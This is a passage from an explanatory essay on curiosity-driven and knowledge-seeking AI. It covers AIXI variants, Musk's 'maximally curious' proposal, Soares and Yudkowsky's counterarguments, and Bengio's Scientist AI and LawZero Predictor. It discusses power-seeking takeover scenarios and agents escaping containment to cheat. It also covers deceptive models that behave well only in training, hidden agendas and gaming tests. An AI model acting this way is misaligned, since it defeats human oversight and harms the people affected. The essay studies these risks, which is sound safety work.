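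Their starting point is Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Call its prediction ζ and AIXI's optimal policy π*. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between the two. Researchers usually estimate empowerment by training a model to guess, from an outcome, which actions led to it. Hayashi and Takahashi put ζ in the place of that guess and π* in the place of the right answer, which gives

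variational empowerment = empowerment − expected total of KL(π*‖ζ)

where the total runs over the steps being considered. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence goes to zero, so variational empowerment rises to its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment as it improves.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because when the divergence shrinks, the estimate of empowerment gets closer to the true value, but the true value doesn't have to change. An agent locked in a cell where its actions make no difference could predict those actions perfectly. Its variational empowerment would then be at its maximum, which would be zero. The equation gives the agent no reason to seek situations where it has more options.

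Hayashi and Takahashi also connect AIXI to active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to minimise "free energy", roughly its prediction error plus a penalty term. They convert AIXI's action values into probabilities, so that the best action is the most probable, and identify the negative of the penalty term as variational empowerment. They take this to show that AIXI's planning already contains a drive to reduce uncertainty, but AIXI values information only as a means to reward.

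The proposal assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate its empowerment. The paper reports no experiments. It also states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any world to which it gives some weight, which conflicts with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The limit result it cites shows only that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's when judged by the agent's own beliefs, and a dogmatic prior could mislead both.

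Another difficulty is that the paper treats empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same thing. An agent with a panel of 1,024 buttons, each with a different effect that it already understands, has 10 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn. If it instead had a fixed telescope pointed at an unexplored part of the sky, it could learn a lot without controlling anything.

The conclusion may still be right for a simpler reason: power is useful for learning. Imagine an agent that learns 1 bit per step and could spend five steps, learning nothing, to build an instrument that yields 3 bits per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, building the instrument is worth 0.9⁵ × 30 ≈ 17.7 bits, and carrying on without it is worth 10. Any agent with a discount factor above about 0.8 would build it, and would have a reason to take over a city if that were the best site for the instrument.

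Hayashi and Takahashi contrast their account with earlier ones, in which an agent seeks power as a means to reward. The telescope builder seeks power as a means to knowledge. That is enough to damage Musk's argument, because an agent can find people interesting and still compete with them for land, energy and freedom of action.

### Curiosity as a goal or as a means

All of this assumes an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, thinks people expect such an AI because they confuse three things: curiosity as something people enjoy and value, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave them, and curiosity as a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value knowledge for its own sake.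 Soares adds in a footnote that even an AI with a curiosity drive would have more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping people around.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it when the estimate is high enough. Decision theorists call this usefulness the value of information.

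For example, suppose an AI gets a reward of 0.5 per step from a familiar lever. A second lever is equally likely to give 0 on every pull or 0.9 on every pull. With ten steps left, trying the second lever raises the AI's expected total from 5 to 6.75. With one step left, trying it lowers the expected total from 0.5 to 0.45, so the AI doesn't try it. A knowledge seeker would pull the second lever in both cases, because one pull gives it 1 bit of information.

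One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery. A curious person might dig at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could notice how often such digging has turned up something valuable and adopt a policy of digging when it takes little effort. It could also adjust the policy much faster than evolution adjusts instincts.

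One example is an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into cheesecake made with the best one and never try anything new again. For most of its existence, an AI like this would have no use for people, even if it had once studied them thoroughly.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with this kind of calculation. That is plausible if the AI's curiosity serves other goals, but by their own reasoning it is much less plausible for a pure knowledge seeker. They argue that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. A knowledge seeker would likewise refuse to stop valuing knowledge, because it would then learn less.

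Readers on LessWrong, the forum where Soares posted his essay, disagreed about whether training would make AIs curious. One expected powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, reasoning that a superintelligent AI could work out when to investigate, but that a curiosity drive would help a system reach that level by improving through its own play. Another argued that an AI learns to be curious only if curiosity raises its reward, and that a fleet of robots that share their experience might not need it. Each robot could stubbornly stick to one theory of the world, and the whole fleet would learn from the ones that failed.

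The first reader's argument is convincing for systems that have to explore to learn, but much less so for a language model that starts with a huge store of human writing. Even if the argument is correct, the resulting AI's curiosity would be mixed with whatever else its training rewarded.

### Rewarding an AI for curious behaviour

Developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and Alexander points out that many different goals could lead to the same rewarded behaviour. An AI trained to act curious might uncover lost cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, whether it had learned to value discovery or to be curious only about things that already exist. An AI with the second goal could pass every test and later forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate what it studies.

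When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truth-seeking, Musk said that its starting assumptions should be as true as possible and consistent with each other. He also expects future training to test an AI's inventions against physics, a test that can't be faked. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He added that Soviet and Nazi physicists had also sought the truth in physics, and this had not made their governments any safer. Musk answered that scientists stuck in a system will do physics within it. His answer explains the physicists' conduct, but it also implies that skill at finding the truth doesn't determine whom the discoveries serve.

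To address deception, Musk wants better tools for tracing a model's mistakes to their origin, and he praised the AI company Anthropic's work on this. Those tools would help whatever goal an AI was given, so they aren't a reason to choose curiosity over other goals.

Alexander prefers AI that follows orders. Companies can use such an AI today and find its faults while it is still weak. A maximally curious AI has no obvious reason to do office work, and it might find insects more interesting than helping researchers make AI safe. Musk could also order an obedient AI to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, which he could not do if he had made curiosity its only goal from the start.

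Musk would presumably reply that nobody will be giving orders to a superintelligence for long. If so, obedience is no more permanent than curiosity, but it still lets people correct mistakes while it lasts. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the premise that people must depend on AI finding them worth keeping, because countries could agree not to build superintelligence.

### From AIXI to trained models

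The theory of knowledge-seeking agents describes ideal agents whose designers simply write down a utility function. Cole Wyeth, who extended AIXI to other utility functions with Hutter, argues for applying this kind of theory to real systems in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). AIXI combines a learned predictive model with planning towards a reward. Pretrained language models are also predictive models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and developers then train them further with rewards. Wyeth accepts that this training doesn't produce a separate planning step that people can inspect, so the theory may overstate how much of a model's workings they can see.

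One commenter objected that AIXI theory is "blind to inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it to pursue. The theory assumes an agent that already has its goal. The objection is especially serious for maximal curiosity, because Musk's argument depends first on training being able to instil that goal.

Wyeth gave two replies. The first is that something similar can happen inside the theory. AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from, and a bad prior could make it keep a false belief about this. It would still maximise expected reward, but to an observer it might look like an agent with the wrong goal.

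The second concerns trained systems directly. Developers reward them across a very wide range of tasks, and a system that generalises well enough to be dangerous might also generalise to seeking reward, as AIXI does. Wyeth lists ways this could fail. The system might behave differently once training stops, or stop caring about reward after reflecting on what it is. It might also have been pursuing a substitute for reward all along, with the difference showing only when circumstances change. Wyeth now takes the last two less seriously but remains unsure.

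If the second reply is right, it counts against Musk's proposal. An AI rewarded for completing tasks would learn to seek reward and would value information only as a means to it. To get a knowledge seeker, developers would have to reward information gain itself, for which they have only imperfect substitutes.

Wyeth expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, and therefore looks for guarantees that don't depend on exact quantities. By that standard, a calculation for AIXI shouldn't be expected to predict the exact step at which a trained model abandons a source of knowledge. The model is more likely to share AIXI's general tendency to lose interest in sources that offer little new information, provided that it values information at all.

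In 2026 Wyeth helped to start AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and aims to apply the results to agents based on language models. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they say this claim needs to be made more rigorous. They don't plan to train language models to be more like AIXI, and would sooner argue against doing so.

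A commenter on the announcement accepted that theorists could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think real systems are following that path. AIXI aims to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to bring about the behaviour they want, and keep the methods that do this well. They currently train a model on human text, then reward it for separate, fairly short tasks, which makes its behaviour easier to judge.

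The same doubt applies to a curiosity bonus, which developers add to help a model learn something else. Theorems about agents with a fixed utility function can't be used to determine whether a model trained with such a bonus keeps seeking information after the bonus stops. An experiment could check this, similar to the tests AIXI Labs intends to run on language-model agents to check its theoretical predictions.

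## Scientist AI and knowledge without seeking

Musk's proposal relies on an AI that seeks more knowledge. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has instead proposed Scientist AI, a system that would know a great deal but have no goals of its own. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the system would explain what people have observed and answer their questions, but it would not act to learn more. If it works as intended, a controller would not need to reward it, confine it or bias its prior to stop it from exploring.

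Michael Cohen, one of the co-authors, had earlier helped design BoMAI and Mentee. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Theories and answers

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model takes a set of observations and generates theories about what causes what. It weights the theories by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior that favours short ones, as Solomonoff's does. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates

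P(Y | X) = Σ w(T) · P(Y | X, T)

where w(T) is the weight of theory T, given the data and the question. This is the mixture again, with answers in place of percepts.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one predicts that a new solvent is harmless while the other predicts that it will explode. The inference machine should put the chance of an explosion at 50%. Ordinary training does not reward a neural network for dividing probability between the theories, so the network may learn only one of them and make its prediction with complete confidence.

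Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The world model could therefore learn from fairly little data, then generate as many practice questions for training the inference machine as the available computing power allows. More computing power would bring the answers closer to the probabilities that the data support, but it couldn't supply facts missing from the data.

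The system does explore in one sense, because it has to search for good theories, but this search happens entirely inside the computer. The proposal compares it to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where a whole peak can go unnoticed. Giving the system every existing scientific theory would at least ensure that it considers those.

### Why it should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues think an AI poses the dangers of an agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. By this definition, a knowledge-seeking agent has a goal even though it receives no reward, because it prefers outcomes from which it learns something. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through the probabilities it reports.

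Scientist AI's training objective depends on a fixed set of data, so no change in the world can improve its score. By contrast, an AI that tried to maximise its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

The objective also has only one best answer to each question, so the system can't choose between answers by their effects. This could change if a forecast influences the event it predicts. If a forecast that a bank will fail would cause a run on the bank, and a forecast that it will survive would reassure its customers, either could prove correct. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't pursue a plan from one to the next.

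A harder problem is that a theory might fit the data and also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda takes extra bits to describe, and that ten extra bits would cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This penalty works against an agenda added to a theory that would otherwise have none. It works less well against a short program that simulates intelligent aliens, the kind of hypothesis Wei Dai raised for BoMAI, because the aliens' goals would come from the simulation and need no extra bits. Limited computing power should count against such a program, since computation spent on the aliens' plans can't be used for prediction. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

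### The same learner without the choice

| | Knowledge-seeking agent | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Environments, with simple ones favoured | Causal theories, with simple ones favoured |
| Learning | Bayes' rule | Neural networks that approximate Bayes' rule |
| Evidence | Percepts that follow its own actions | Data that people supply |
| Output | The action with the most expected information | The probability of an answer |
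| Value of learning | Its entire utility | None |
| Memory between outputs | Its full history | None |

Scientist AI only predicts, as Solomonoff induction does, so the results for passive learners apply to its ideal version. In the earlier example of two corridors, if all its data came from the left one, it would keep reporting that it is unsure about the right one until someone else went to look.

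### Choosing experiments by information gain

A system that never requests new data would be a poor scientific assistant. Suppose 1,024 theories are equally likely and exactly one is true. Finding it takes ten experiments if each rules out half of the remaining theories, but about 512 on average if each tests a single theory, because the first such test has an expected information gain of only 0.011 bits. Most of the assistant's value would come from choosing experiments well, and information gain is the natural criterion.

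Bengio and colleagues therefore include a generator that recommends experiments, with a higher probability for those that promise more information about which theory is true. To score a candidate experiment, Scientist AI draws a theory according to the current weights and simulates the result that this theory predicts. The score is

log₂ [ P(result | theory) / P(result) ]

where the denominator averages over all the theories. Say two equally likely theories disagree about whether a mineral glows under ultraviolet light. One gives this a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If the simulation draws the first theory and the mineral glows, the score is 0.85 bits. If it doesn't glow, the score is −2.32. Over many simulations the scores average 0.53 bits, which is the expected information gain. A neural network learns to predict this average from a description of the experiment,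 and its predictions then train the generator. People carry out the recommended experiments or simulate them, and add the results to the data.

Knowledge-seeking can return at this point. A laboratory that always ran the top-ranked experiment would behave like a knowledge-seeking agent that looks one step ahead, with people carrying out its actions. In the example of the two theories about a town, causing a famine would yield 1 bit of information. If a survey yielded 0.25 bits and the generator recommended these two experiments in proportion to their information, it would propose the famine 80% of the time.

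The generator still differs from the ideal knowledge-seeking agent. It learns from simulated results, so its score is the same whether or not anyone does the experiment, and it has no reason to persuade people or acquire a laboratory. It also scores one experiment at a time, but this gives limited protection because a single experiment could begin with building an enormous instrument. People can also restrict which theories count. If they ask only about theories of one disease, an experiment scores nothing for what it would reveal about human nature. The controller of an ideal knowledge-seeking agent cannot make such a restriction once the agent is running.

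Mentee's human mentors also do the dangerous exploring for it, but they choose what to explore. With Scientist AI, the machine proposes the exploration and people decide whether to do it, which protects them only if they sometimes refuse.

### Screening the experiments

Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI itself as a guardrail. Before anyone saw a proposed experiment, the system would estimate the chance that the experiment violates some plausible reading of the safety rules, and reject it if the chance was too high. This should stop the famine, but it is less reliable for experiments whose dangers are unknown, because the guardrail can detect only the harms that its theories predict. The information-seeking agent has the same weakness with traps.

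A cautious guardrail would also block some of the most useful research. An experiment is informative when the theories disagree about its result. If they disagree only about the colour of a crystal, the guardrail would allow the experiment. But if one of four equally likely theories predicts an explosion, the risk is 25%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the experiment even though it could show whether that theory is right.

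Bengio and colleagues also consider the possibility that an AI might tamper with the sources of its information gain. They would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect. This hypothetical world must be consistent with the data, because a question about a world with zero probability has no right answer.

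*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second one to screen its experiments, and why anyone would use an untrusted AI if the guardrail were just as capable. The screening is needed because a ranking of experiments by information gain, even an honest one, doesn't account for harm. The second question is harder to answer, because Bengio and colleagues do want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Their main reason for guarding agents at all is that other people may build them anyway.

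Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, acting on the answers and feeding back the results. An automated laboratory that ran every recommended experiment would be such an agent, with knowledge as its goal. They propose guardrails against such uses, as well as laws and treaties, because they don't think technical measures alone can prevent them.

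### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks. LawZero had by then published a mathematical argument that its own system would be safer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the part of the system that answers questions, called the Predictor.

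The Predictor would learn from data that separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proof counts as a fact. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website would be recorded only as something the society had published, and the Predictor would have to infer whether the sentence was true. This should let it learn from what people write without picking up their goals. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for a program that would label the data, but they have not yet built one.

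They also require "consequence-invariant" training, which never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects its answers would have. This rules out rewarding the Predictor for information gained in use or for profit. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its direction. A consequence-invariant forecaster cannot steer the point towards +5, because the rule would make it steer equally hard towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. The protection depends on such symmetries, and the paper does not analyse how many exist in the real world.

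The main theorem concerns versions of the Predictor that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. It groups all possible versions by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and then states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous versions in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

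Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of versions of the Predictor made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They give this figure only as an illustration, because mistakes with a common cause are not independent. For example, a single flaw in how the Predictor models emotional dependence could produce thousands of mistakes.

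The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on C and R being small, but nobody can calculate either one in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low but could not establish that it is right. The theorem also does not cover misuse, harm that the data gave no reason to expect, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the Predictor.

In other work from 2026, LawZero's researchers studied whether language models can recognise two kinds of noise in their own internal activity. Developers have used one kind during training and sometimes add the other when a model is in use, so a model that could tell them apart might work out whether it is in training and behave well only then. That would be a problem for LawZero's short-term plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger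 safety system, in which partly independent controls supplement its assessments.

### Who goes looking for the data

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a useful AI has to run experiments, gather information and ask questions, and that a system that did none of these would lose out to competitors. They reply that the whole system can do these things as long as the Predictor does not choose them for its own ends. Ordinary code that people can inspect would control when the system searches a database or runs a simulation, and the Predictor would receive the results as part of the question.

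They allow a learned component to choose these searches if it is trained to bring the Predictor's answers closer to the ideal ones. Such a component would seek a limited kind of knowledge. The ideal answers already follow from the data and the question, so it would mainly make up for limited computing power.

In the proposal, the people and programs around the Predictor seek new facts about the world, and the Predictor itself does not. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy assumes that, as the data grow, they reveal everything that observation could reveal about how the world works. A fixed archive would not meet that condition, so somebody has to keep running informative experiments.

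The results of those experiments can enter the data for the next training run. The current Predictor gains nothing from them, but its recommendations affect what the next Predictor learns. The theorem takes each run's data as given. A generator that ranks experiments by information gain also cannot recommend a test of a theory the system has not generated. A laboratory could guard against this by regularly running experiments the system ranks low, so that each new Predictor learns partly from evidence the previous one did not recommend collecting.
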